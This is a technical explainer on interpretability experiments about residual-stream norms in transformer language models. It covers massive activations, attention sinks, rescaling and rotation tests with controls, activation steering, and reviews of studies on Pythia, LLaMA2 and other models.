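To show that a model uses a reference, researchers would have to find a component that stays the same across tokens, show that later weights respond to it, and change it alone to see whether the model behaves as if the norm had changed. In the example above, doubling c from 5 to 10 in a stream of norm 100 would raise the normalized reference to about 6.4, the value that normally indicates a norm of 50. Doubling the entire stream would leave the normalized reference at 3.2.

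### How one coordinate can dominate the normalized stream

Massive activations affect the model in a better-documented way. Sun and colleagues use the term for a coordinate whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. There are only a few of them, always in the same coordinates of a given model:

| Model | Largest coordinates | Median | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
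| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | first token, first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781 | 0.4 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | first token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations can exceed 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear within a single layer, stay almost constant through most of the network, and shrink again in the last few layers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they build up gradually over many layers in other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT.

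Suppose the first token of a prompt has the two largest coordinates listed for LLaMA2-7B, and its other 4,094 coordinates have an ordinary size of about 0.5. The two large coordinates have a combined norm of 3,044, while the others have a combined norm of 32. After normalization, the two large coordinates have sizes of about 55 and 33, and the others shrink to about 0.01. At an ordinary token, normalization would turn a coordinate of 0.5 into about 1. The next sublayer therefore receives almost the same vector regardless of what the first token's other coordinates encode about the word. Sun and colleagues observed this in LLaMA2-7B, where the normalized vectors of such tokens have two distinct nonzero entries and are near zero elsewhere.

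Since keys and values are computed from the normalized stream, they are nearly constant too. This lets the token serve as an attention sink, a token that later tokens attend to regardless of its content. A sink is useful because softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. For example, if the current token's query gives a score of 1 with the sink's key and −4 with each of 20 other keys, softmax puts 88% of the weight on the sink.

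For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", LLaMA2-7B attends mainly to "Summer" and the first period. Sun and colleagues found that what these two tokens contribute to the output is nearly identical for every token that attends to them. Their contribution therefore works like a bias, a fixed vector that the attention unit adds whatever the text is about.

### Removing the massive activations

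Sun and colleagues tested how much the LLaMA2 models depend on these coordinates by changing them at the layer where they first appear. They either set them to zero or replaced each with its average over 100 texts:

| Model | Change | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
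| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to the average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the very large coordinates to zero reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, although in LLaMA2-7B this changed only four numbers. Setting the same number of ordinary coordinates to zero did no harm. Replacing the large coordinates with their averages worked as well as keeping the original values, so the models need these coordinates to be large but don't use the way they vary between texts. We therefore can't learn much about the prompt from the first token's norm, even though it is enormous.

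It would be easy to interpret the collapse as proof that the first token's stream has to be long. But setting the coordinates to zero also changes its direction almost completely. In the example from LLaMA2-7B, one can bring the norm down to 32 in two ways, and they have very different effects on what the next sublayer receives:

| First token's stream | Norm | The two large coordinates after RMSNorm | A coordinate of 0.5 after RMSNorm |
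|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3,045 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.01 |
| All coordinates divided by 95 | 32 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.01 |
| Two large coordinates set to zero | 32 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Dividing the whole vector by 95 doesn't change the key and value that the next attention unit computes for this token, so the sink stays in place there. In later layers, each write would turn the shorter stream more, and the sink might weaken. Setting the two coordinates to zero removes the sink immediately. It also makes all the other coordinates about 95 times larger after normalization, so information about the word comes through at full strength. Sun and colleagues' test doesn't separate these two kinds of damage, but neither comes from the shorter length alone.

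If massive activations exist to provide an attention bias, a model that already has one shouldn't develop them. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that didn't belong to any token. It performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. A third model, with an extra learned token at the start of each text, still developed them.

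### How the coordinates develop during training

McClendon and colleagues tracked these coordinates during training. In Pythia-410m, the three largest made up 55% of the sink token's squared norm after 16,000 steps and 99% after 143,000. The norm of the remaining coordinates therefore fell from about 67% of the token's norm to 10%, and the normalized vector became much closer to constant, even though the token's total norm peaked and then declined.

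McClendon and colleagues also saw size and composition change in different directions in a smaller model they trained themselves. In one layer, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median rose throughout training to about 400. The largest coordinate, which is the massive activation, started to shrink after about 20,000 steps, but the median shrank faster. The massive activation's share of the normalized stream was therefore probably still growing, although a researcher who tracked only its size would have concluded that it was fading.

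The peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay strength, so decay four times as strong would halve it. Chance seems to determine which coordinates become large. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed have no top-three coordinate in common. Within one run, though, the eventual top three are already in place after about 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

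The large coordinates can also substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three reduced the attention to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. When one is removed, the other two still dominate the normalized vector, so an experiment that removes only one can easily underestimate how much the sink depends on the group.

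The absolute length of the stream may still have a purpose during training. A sink receives attention from many later tokens, so it collects gradients from all of them. Since the normalization shrinks gradients in proportion to the length of the stream, a very long stream would limit their total. McClendon and colleagues take this explanation from Chen, Lin and Yao (2026). They report that Chen, Lin and Yao tested it by weakening the gradients that flow back through the values, which suppressed the massive activations but not the attention sinks.

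### Sinks without massive activations

The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that a sink can form without a long stream, and so do the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in one attention layer. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network, close to the norms of other tokens. Baroni and colleagues had penalized differences in length, but they saw the same change in experiments without the penalty. The likely reason is that dividing by a constant passes an extreme length on to the next sublayer instead of removing it.

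Most of the sinks remained. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of attention heads giving at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, even though the norm had shrunk to about a seventh of its peak. The modified model must have other ways to direct attention to the first token, perhaps because it can still detect the token's position.

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, similarly found that an attention sink can form before the massive activation appears. They counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others, while the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. Massive activations therefore can't explain why the sinks at layer 3 formed early, though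 they may help maintain them later.

Yang and Song also edited the streams directly. After a given layer, they subtracted the average stream of all tokens in a prompt and changed how strongly the tokens differed along each main direction of variation. They kept the total squared length of these differences fixed and compared the results with random changes of the same size. The changes derived from natural differences between prompts weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. Individual tokens' streams could still become longer or shorter, so the experiment doesn't isolate direction completely. But the total size was the same in every comparison, so the difference from the random changes must come from how the edit was distributed over the directions of the stream.

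## How to test whether a norm change has an effect

Take the invented example from the start again. Streams at block 20 have an average norm of 60 on arithmetic prompts and 50 on small talk. To find out whether this 20% difference affects the output, a researcher can give the arithmetic streams the small-talk norm, keep their directions, and see what the model then predicts. This is a rescaling test:

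1. Choose the depth and the tokens in advance. Record the stream of each token there, before any normalization, on a few hundred prompts of each class.
2. Replace each arithmetic stream x by (r/‖x‖)·x, where r is the norm it should have. Multiplying every vector by 50/60 = 0.83 keeps the natural variation between tokens. Drawing each r at random from the small-talk norms also matches their spread. Then do the reverse, stretching the small-talk streams by 1.2.
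3. Let the remaining sublayers run with their weights unchanged. If the model goes on to generate text, rescale each new token at the same depth too. Otherwise the change applies only to the prompt.
4. Compare the next-token probabilities p of the normal run with the probabilities q of the rescaled run. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero only if the two are identical. Also measure the behavior of interest, such as accuracy or how often the model writes out its working.
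5. Compare the effect with the difference it is supposed to explain. If the model writes out its working on 80% of arithmetic prompts and 5% of small talk, and the rescaling lowers the 80% to 77%, the norm accounts for at most 3 of the 75 points.

Both runs should use the same prompts, so that the researcher can compare them prompt by prompt. Effects that go in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out in the average change in accuracy, but not in the average KL divergence, because KL divergence is never negative.

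### Measuring the right norm

Software often returns the last hidden state after the final normalization, which removes most of the information about its length. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documentation warns that some models do this. Modular's software for running language models has separate settings for hidden states and for hidden states after the final norm. In one study of Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei saved normalized vectors for the last layer but added the steering vectors to the stream before normalization.

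A simple check is to multiply the returned vector directly by the unembedding. If the result matches the model's logits, the vector was already normalized. In models that also transform the logits, the comparison has to use the logits from before that step. Differences in the norm of a normalized vector come from the learned gain and the vector's direction, not from the stream's norm before normalization.

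In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) studied how the size and spread of streams change when a model gets unfamiliar inputs. They took their final-layer norms from the last hidden state that the library returned and described it as the stream after the last block, so the check is needed here. They also preferred the distance between the streams of different inputs to the norm, because a global scale factor alone can change the norm. But it changes distances too. If every stream becomes 1.2 times longer, so does every distance between them. The angle between two streams, or the distance between their normalized versions, doesn't change.

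Averaging norms over tokens can also mislead. Suppose the first token has norm 3,000 and every other token has norm 50. The average is 198 for a prompt of 20 tokens and 124 for one of 40, so the shorter prompt seems to have 60% larger norms, although the tokens after the first have the same norm in both. Experimenters should exclude the first token from both the average and the rescaling, or test it separately. Other tokens can have extreme norms too, so reporting medians helps. In a Llama 3.1 8B that Sharma and colleagues had fine-tuned on math, a linear approximation of layer 3 multiplied the median token's norm by 8.5 on religion questions, and some tokens' norms by more than 600.

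### Controls

Some controls have a result that the algebra fixes in advance, so they test the code. Others give something to compare the effect with.

| Control | Expected result | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1 | no change | the editing code itself alters the run |
| Rescale just before the final normalization | no change in the logits | the edit is in the wrong place, or the model isn't ordinary pre-norm |
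| Divide the later writes by the factor and leave the stream alone | same logits as the rescaling | the edit does something other than change the balance between old and new content |
| Use factors above and below 1 | opposite effects, if the behavior depends steadily on the norm | general disruption |
| Use the same factor on random tokens | a smaller effect | the chosen tokens have no special role |
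| Rotate the stream by an equal displacement | depends on the model | any change of this size would do the same |
| Hold the later normalized inputs fixed | only the direct effect remains | later sublayers' reactions are mistaken for a direct effect |

**Rescaling before the final normalization.** If the researcher accidentally rescales the vector after the normalization instead, a factor of 1.2 makes every logit 1.2 times larger (apart from any LayerNorm bias). The model then seems more confident, which would look like a discovery. A factor of 2 is convenient for this check because it adds no rounding error to the stream.

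By the rescaling identity derived earlier, multiplying the stream by *a* gives the same logits as dividing every later write by *a*. Running both versions in 32-bit arithmetic avoids noticeable rounding differences.

**Factors above and below 1.** When a write is perpendicular to the stream and 10% as long, scaling the stream by 1.2 reduces the turn the write causes by 0.9°, and scaling it by 1/1.2 increases the turn by 1.1°. For a write of this size, the two changes are nearly equal and opposite. If both factors lower accuracy by about the same amount, the model most likely does worse on any unusual balance between old and new content. If the model writes out more working with one factor and less with the other, the result is consistent with a dependence on the norm or on that balance.

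A researcher who suspects that the norm matters at the tokens of an arithmetic expression should also apply the same scaling factor to an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens at similar positions. Repeating the whole test on a third class of prompts, such as legal text, also shows whether the effect has anything to do with arithmetic.

**Rotation.** Shrinking a stream from norm 60 to 50 moves its endpoint by 10. To move it equally far without changing its length, rotate it by the angle

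θ = 2·arcsin(|a − 1|/2)

which is 9.6° for a = 0.83. If u is a direction perpendicular to x with length one, the rotated stream is cos θ·x + sin θ·‖x‖·u. The next sublayer receives a different input at once, whereas after a rescaling its input stays the same. Random choices of u can be too gentle a comparison, since the later weights may hardly respond to them, so it is worth also rotating toward the streams of other prompts.

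A fair comparison between a change of norm and a rotation requires both to move the vector by the same distance. Sharma and colleagues inserted several linear maps after layer 23 of their math model and measured accuracy on high-school math questions. A map fitted to undo the layer's average effect gave 37.5%, against 36.0% for the full model and 37.8% with the layer removed. Random rotations lowered accuracy to about 25%, which is chance level with four answers. All these maps changed the norm by only 4% to 14%, so the large drop must come from the change in direction. But a fully random rotation in thousands of dimensions turns a vector by about 90°, which moves it by 1.41 times its length, while a 10% change of norm moves it by only 0.1 times its length. We therefore can't use this drop to compare a small rotation with a small change of norm.

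To hold the later inputs fixed, the researcher saves the normalized input of every later sublayer in the normal run and feeds these in again after the rescaling. Each later sublayer then computes its original write, so the final stream is a·x(l) plus the original sum of later writes. Any remaining change in the logits comes directly from the changed proportion of x(l) to the later writes. The rest of the rescaling's original effect came from later sublayers receiving different inputs. If the researcher rescales only "France" in "The capital of France is", holding the inputs fixed removes the whole effect on the next word, because "France" can reach the stream of "is" only through attention.

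An experimenter can also narrow the effect down to a range of layers by multiplying the stream by a at sublayer l and dividing it by a at a later sublayer m. After the division, the stream equals x(l) plus 1/a times the writes made in between, and all writes from m onwards are added at full size. Moving m shows how many layers have to run with weakened writes before the output changes.

### Four operations called scaling

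Papers use the word "scaling" for operations with quite different effects on the next sublayer. A researcher can multiply:

- the whole stream, x → a·x
- one component of it, along a direction u of length one, x → x + (a − 1)(u·x)u
- a sublayer's write, x + F(N(x)) → x + a·F(N(x))
- an added vector, x + v → x + a·v

Take a stream (80, 60, 0) with norm 100, a write (0, 0, 20), and a steering vector v = (30, −40, 0). Doubling has these effects:

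| What is doubled | Stream with factor 1 | Stream with factor 2 | Norms | Turn between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stream | (80, 60, 0) | (160, 120, 0) | 100 and 200 | 0° |
| Its second coordinate | (80, 60, 0) | (80, 120, 0) | 100 and 144 | 19.4° |
| The write | (80, 60, 20) | (80, 60, 40) | 102 and 108 | 10.5° |
| The added vector | (110, 20, 0) | (140, −20, 0) | 112 and 141 | 18.4° |

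The first operation is the only one that changes just the vector's length. It produces the largest change of norm in the table, and it is the only one that doesn't affect the next sublayer. Setting a massive activation to zero is an example of the second operation, and changing the steering dose is an example of the fourth.

### Learned multipliers

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used two of these operations. They multiplied a vector h by (1 + βα), where α is a number learned for each layer and token, and β is a shared number that sets the strength and sign of the change. In some experiments h was the output of an attention unit or MLP, and in others it was the whole residual stream after a block.

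Each prompt had a correct answer and a competing wrong one. For example, one prompt began "The capital of Germany is Paris" and then asked for the capital of Germany, so Berlin was correct and Paris was wrong. Training set the multipliers so that β = 1 favored the correct answer and β = −1 favored the wrong one. It also penalized changes to the rest of the next-token distribution, measured by KL divergence, and unnecessary deviations of the multipliers from 1.

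When the method scales the whole stream of GPT-2 XL, it learns one multiplier for each of 19 tokens at each of 48 layers, or 912 numbers in total. Learned steering vectors at the same places need about 1.46 million. In a search over training settings on GPT-2 Small, the two methods traded off flipped answers against side effects about equally well. The vectors did better in a direct comparison on new capital-city prompts, which used one set of training settings. The multipliers missed the required order of the two answers by 1.57 logits on average, summed over both signs of β, compared with 0.12 for the vectors.

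Stoehr and colleagues describe their method as changing only the signed magnitude of a vector. That is true of the vector they multiply, but when that vector is a write, scaling it changes the stream's direction, as in the third row of the table. The multiplier, 1 + βα, can also be negative, which reverses the vector. A test of length alone must therefore multiply the whole stream by a positive number.

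The whole-stream experiments come closer to such a test. Training tended to lengthen the streams of the correct answer's token in the prompt and to shorten those of the wrong one. Attention receives those streams only after normalization, so this result doesn't show that later layers treat a longer stream as more important. Lengthening a name's stream makes later writes to that token smaller relative to the stream, so what the stream already contained, probably including which name it is, stays a larger share of it. This would be enough to make the name easier to copy.

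Multipliers at successive layers also compound. Six layers with a factor of 1.1 each lengthen the original content by a factor of 1.77, so a map of individually small multipliers can represent a large intervention. Training selected the multipliers for their effect on the answer, so the experiments show that rescaling can flip an answer, but not whether the norm differences that occur naturally between prompts ever do. The largest models in these experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters.

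### Turning down one layer's write

*TAPIOCA* contains a test of the third kind of scaling. Sharma and colleagues were trying to explain why removing certain layers can make a model more accurate on tasks unlike those it was tuned for. On the broad exam benchmark MMLU, their math-tuned Llama improved from 36.7% to 44.1% when a search procedure had chosen which layers to drop. To see whether a gradual change would also help, they kept every layer in place and multiplied the combined write of one of the chosen layers by a factor between 1 and 0:

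| Factor on the write | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 | 37.4% |
| 0.6 | 37.0% |
| 0.4 | 37.8% |
| 0.2 | 37.8% |
| 0 | 38.9% |

Sharma and colleagues describe the improvement as essentially monotone with no reversals, though accuracy dips slightly at 0.6. They report a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds for the unmodified model, so most differences between neighboring rows are too small to interpret. The total gain of 2.2 points is probably real.

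The table supports the conclusion that the size of the layer's contribution causes the loss of accuracy, at least for the one layer tested. It doesn't follow that the length of the stream is responsible, because a weaker write changes both the length and the direction of the stream, and the next layer receives only the direction. Two further runs would help separate these effects. In the first, the researcher keeps the write at full strength but then rescales the stream to the norm it has without the write. In the second, the researcher removes the write and then restores the stream to its usual norm. If accuracy improves in the second run but not in the first, the improvement comes from the change in direction.

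### Keeping the change at its natural size

An intervention can have a strong effect just because it is far larger than anything that occurs in the model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how large this mismatch can be for function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average outputs of selected attention heads while the model performs a task.

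They gave models ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. In a shuffled version of each prompt, the examples had the wrong answers attached, which hid the task. Adding the function vector to the last token's stream was supposed to restore the right behavior. The natural change for comparison is the difference between the last token's streams on the correct and shuffled prompts at the same layer:

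| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Median norm of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Norm of the function vector as used | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of inserting the correct prompt's stream at this layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The effects are averages over 64 new prompts per model. Each effect is the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, divided by the gain from a reference intervention. The reference intervention replaces the last token's stream with the one from the correct prompt at this layer and every later one. Since this includes the last layer, it reproduces the correct prompt's prediction, so an effect of 1 means the tested change recovers the whole average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

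The function vector recovers 54% or 82% of that difference at its usual strength, but less than 2% when scaled to the natural size. A researcher who reported only the first result could easily conclude that the model normally performs the task by moving its residual stream in this direction.

Size alone doesn't explain the effect either. Shih and colleagues tried other vectors of the same norm. In Llama, these vectors had effects from −0.316 to 0.085, well below the function vector's 0.824. In Qwen, a random vector had an effect of 0.175, but three others had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, larger than the function vector's own. The three were another task's function vector, the difference between the correct and shuffled streams for the prompt being tested, and an average of that difference over separate prompts. Comparing Qwen's function vector only with random vectors would have made it look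 much more specific than it is.

These two settings were chosen because steering worked well in them, and the edits affect one token at one layer. The natural change could still be important despite the small effect at natural size. Information about the task could also be in the streams of earlier tokens, which the one-layer edit leaves in their shuffled state.

The main result of a norm test should therefore come from the factor actually observed, here 1.2 or its inverse. Larger factors help show where the model begins to respond. If nothing happens at 1.2 and the answers change at 10, the observed difference probably has little effect at that layer. Kazei added a similar check after steering Gemma 2 2B with vectors whose norm was 6 to 25 times that of its residual stream. At a more moderate 0.31 times the stream's norm, the refusal direction still turned 30% of made-up answers into refusals,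 against 3% to 7% for random directions of equal length.

### What the results leave open

Suppose rescaling by 1.2 changes nothing measurable, and the controls behave as expected. The norm can still predict which prompts are arithmetic. The model could even be using information about the norm, through a fixed reference component of the kind described earlier, which this test can't detect. To test for this, rescale everything except the suspected component. With u as its direction, the new stream is

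a·x + (1 − a)(u·x)u

This changes the stream's direction, so the researcher has to compare it with the same edit for other directions whose components are equally large.

A null result also applies only to the depth and tokens tested. If arithmetic streams are already longer at block 10, the writes in blocks 10 to 19 are smaller relative to the streams, which affects their direction. Rescaling at block 20 doesn't reverse that effect. Testing several depths helps, as does rescaling at block 10 and checking whether the difference in norm returns.

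If the output does change, in opposite ways for factors above and below 1, the norm has a causal effect in this model at this depth. But this doesn't show that any sublayer reads the norm, because dividing the later writes by 1.2 produces the same output without lengthening the stream at block 20. The simplest explanation is that the later writes have less influence on a longer stream. Showing that the model reads the norm would require the separate test for a reference component.

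## Experiments that change length and direction separately

In most of the models researchers have tested, rotating the residual stream vector harms next-word prediction far more than rescaling it, when both changes move the vector the same distance. Vardhan and Teja (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*. They also found that rescaling did more harm when the task was judging whether a verb agrees with its subject, and concluded that length has its own role in grammar.

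### Equal displacements in Pythia

Vardhan and Teja's main model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, streams of 1,024 numbers and LayerNorm. They changed every token's stream at each of layers 8 to 15, where norms are typically between 15 and 25. For a chosen displacement δ, they either rescaled or rotated each stream h. Rescaling multiplied it by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, with the sign picked at random. Rotation turned it toward a random perpendicular direction and kept its length. Both operations move the endpoint of the vector by exactly δ, as in the rotation control described earlier. For a stream of norm 20, δ = 5 means a 25% change of length or a rotation of 14.4°. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

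They measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences. The unmodified model's loss is 4.107. They also used 200 sentence pairs, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. The model is right about a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, which the unmodified model does for 89.5% of the pairs.

| Displacement δ | Rise in loss, rotation | Rise in loss, rescaling | Drop in agreement accuracy, rotation | Drop in agreement accuracy, rescaling |
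|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.042 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 1.6 points | 20.4 points |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 | 12.4 points | 33.5 points |
| 15 | 7.718 | 4.600 | 22.1 points | 36.0 points |
| 20 | 7.750 | 5.433 | – | – |

Rotation raises the loss about 43 times as much as rescaling does at δ = 1, and 1.4 times as much at δ = 20. But rescaling lowers agreement accuracy more, even when the two raise the loss by similar amounts. Rotation at δ = 5 raises the loss by 3.757 and lowers agreement accuracy by 1.6 points, while rescaling at δ = 10 raises the loss by 3.262 and lowers agreement accuracy by 33.5 points.

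### How eight rescalings add up

A single rescaling would change length fairly cleanly, but Vardhan and Teja rescaled at eight layers in a row, and the changes accumulate. If a stream of norm 20 shrinks by 5 three times, its norm falls to 5, apart from what the layers in between add. By the rescaling identity, this is equivalent to making all later writes about four times as large. A perpendicular write of norm 4 turns a stream of norm 20 by 11°, but a stream of norm 5 by 39°.

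The steps don't all shrink the stream, because their sign is random. The displacements that Vardhan and Teja report suggest that the sign is drawn again at each layer. If it stayed the same, two steps of 5 would move the stream by about 10. If it were redrawn, the second step would cancel the first half the time, so the average displacement would be about 5. The reported average at layer 9 is 5.78. After eight steps, random signs alone would give an average of 10.9, and the reported average is 12.7.

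Even with random signs, many streams would become very short. Without the writes, a stream that starts at norm 20 would reach zero within eight steps in 18% of cases at δ = 5 and in 51% at δ = 10. In a real run, the writes keep the stream from vanishing, but they can come to make up nearly all of it. This probably explains why the damage from rescaling increases about 80-fold between δ = 1 and δ = 5, while the damage from rotation increases tenfold.

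At δ = 20, some streams would also reverse direction. Vardhan and Teja state that δ must be smaller than the norm and always is, but their range of norms starts at 15. Reducing a norm of 15 by 20 multiplies the stream by −0.33.

Their measurements of attention show the delay that the algebra predicts. They recorded how widely each layer's attention spreads over the tokens, measured by its entropy, and how much this changed at δ = 5:

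| Layer | Change after rotation | Change after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| 10 | +0.073 | +0.025 |
| 11 | +0.142 | +0.056 |

Rotating the residual stream at layer 8 changes attention at layer 9, but rescaling it at layer 8 doesn't affect attention until layer 10, after layer 9 has added its output to the stream.

The two kinds of change were therefore equal in size only at the first step. By layer 15 the rotated streams were 35.9 away from their normal positions and the rescaled ones 12.7, and by the final layer the distances were 123.8 and 38.9. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this gap in distance contributes to the difference in loss. Some of the gap comes from repeating the change, because random rotations almost never cancel each other the way a stretch and a shrink do.

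### Why agreement might suffer more from rescaling

Vardhan and Teja attribute the agreement result to a link between the residual stream's norm and sentence structure. They measured each word's parse depth, the number of grammatical links between it and the root of the sentence, which is usually the main verb. The correlation between parse depth and norm was 0.142. With about 12,000 tokens, that is very unlikely to be chance, but parse depth accounts for only 2% of the variance in norm.

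Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. The paper interprets this as evidence that rescaling destroys information the model needs. But adding random amounts to the norms would weaken their correlation with anything, whether or not the model uses it. Rotation doesn't change the norm at the layer where it is applied, so the correlation mostly remains.

Vardhan and Teja also trained simple classifiers to identify a word's part of speech. Classifiers given only the norm were about 19% accurate at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20, barely above the chance level of 16.7%. Those given only the direction were 75% to 83% accurate. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction stores the grammatical category and the norm controls how the model uses it.

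However, the rescaling identity implies that the wrong balance between old and new content is what hurts agreement. That balance could still matter for grammar in particular, for example if the model needs a certain balance to keep track of which noun is the subject, but this wouldn't require any sublayer to read the length.

Part of the contrast may also arise because random rotations do little damage on this task. The test depends on a narrow comparison, such as that between "run" and "runs". In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 3% of its length along any given direction, so a random rotation might barely affect that comparison while disturbing thousands of others. At δ = 10, the rotated model's loss is about 11.2, worse than the 10.8 it would get by guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, yet it gets 77.1% of the agreement pairs right. Rotating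 the streams of singular subjects toward those of plural ones would be a harder test. Vardhan and Teja note that such targeted rotations could give different results.

The random signs could also distort the comparison between sentences. By chance, the grammatical sentence of a pair could get mostly stretches and the ungrammatical one mostly shrinks. If this raised the loss by 0.2 per token in one and 1.2 in the other, the difference between their log-probabilities over ten tokens would change by 10, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Preferring the right verb by a factor of 20 contributes only 3 to that difference. Using the same signs for both sentences would remove this source of error. That it affected the result is a guess, but it would push accuracy toward 50%, and rescaling at δ = 15 lowered accuracy to 53.5%.

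### Restoring attention and LayerNorm outputs

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja ran the model normally, saved some of its intermediate results and inserted them into a run with changed streams. They then measured how much of the rise in loss this removed at δ = 5:

| What they restored | Recovery after rotation | Recovery after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
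| LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 | 13.7% | 29.9% |

They interpret this as two pathways, one from direction through attention and one from length through LayerNorm. However, ε aside, a LayerNorm output can differ after a rescaling only if the stream's direction has changed by that point. The 29.9% therefore measures damage from changed directions. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs makes every write in layers 8 to 15 match the normal run, which partially implements the control that holds later inputs fixed. The remaining 70% comes from adding these writes to streams of the wrong length and from how layers 16 to 23 respond.

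The percentages don't behave like shares of separate pathways either. In Pythia, restoring the LayerNorm outputs also restores the attention and MLP outputs, which are computed from them. If the damage from each part simply added up, restoring the LayerNorm outputs after a rotation should recover at least as much as restoring attention alone, but it recovered less than half as much. Restoring attention in just layers 12 to 15 recovered 25.0%. One possible reason the fuller repair recovered less is that the MLPs partly offset the damage when the stream is rotated, and restoring their normal outputs removes this correction.

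### Larger Pythia, OPT and TinyLlama

In Pythia-1.4B, rotation raised the loss 56.8 times as much as rescaling did at δ = 2 and 24.4 times as much at δ = 5. In the smaller model, the ratios were 23.2 and 5.4. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction becomes relatively more important as models grow. But they used the same displacements in both models, and the larger model's residual stream may have a larger norm, which would make each displacement a smaller fraction of it. The ratio is highest for small fractions, so a larger norm alone would raise the ratio. The larger model's ratio at δ = 5 (24.4) is close to the smaller model's at δ = 2 (23.2), as one would expect if the norm were about 2.5 times as large.

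The repair result also held in the larger model, where restoring attention repaired 23.8% of the damage from rotation and 2.0% of the damage from rescaling. The entropy result did not hold, because rotation slightly reduced the entropy of attention in that model.

OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, gave a similar loss ratio of 32.7 at δ = 2. But restoring attention recovered more after rescaling (34.4%) than after rotation (27.0%), the opposite of Pythia. In TinyLlama-1.1B, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at δ = 2, which reverses even the main result. Vardhan and Teja therefore limit their claims to the Pythia family and suspect that TinyLlama differs because it uses RMSNorm.

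RMSNorm cannot be the whole explanation, because it cancels a positive factor as completely as LayerNorm does. Another possible explanation is that TinyLlama's residual streams have small norms. Vardhan and Teja report typical norms only for Pythia-410M, so this is inference. If TinyLlama's streams had norm 3 at these layers, one shrinking step of 2 would reduce the norm to 1, and a second would reverse the vector's direction. Rescaling would then be extremely destructive even at a displacement that looks small.

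But short streams also make rotation more severe. For a stream of norm 3, a displacement of 2 means a turn of 39° at each of the eight layers. In Pythia-410M at δ = 20, where the displacement is about as large as the stream, rotation still did more damage. Short streams could bring the ratio close to 1, but they probably don't explain a ratio of 0.2. TinyLlama may also be unusually insensitive to random directions, in which case reweighting its writes could do more harm than a random turn. Repeating the test with displacements set to a fixed fraction of each stream's norm would show how much of the reversal is due to scale.

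### Scrambling or halving most of the stream

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. Guda studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and ran the main tests of direction against length on ten of them, all instruction-tuned.

Guda first splits each stream into four perpendicular parts. The first is the component along the unembedding direction of the token the model is about to predict. The next two lie along the directions in which streams differ most between prompts. For questions with short fixed answers, one of these parts spans about 4 directions and the other about 10. The fourth part is the rest of the stream, which covers over 99% of its dimensions.

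To change the direction of the remainder, Guda shuffled its coordinates and flipped their signs at random, which roughly preserves its norm. To change its length, Guda halved it. For the two small parts, a random rotation took the place of the shuffling. Each change happened once, about an eighth of the way through the network, and the table gives the average KL divergence of the next-token predictions from the normal ones:

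| Part changed | Direction scrambled | Length halved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of directions (about 4) | 0.052 | 0.010 | 5 |
| Second set of directions (about 10) | 0.038 | 0.005 | 8 |
| Remainder | 2.846 | 0.047 | 61 |

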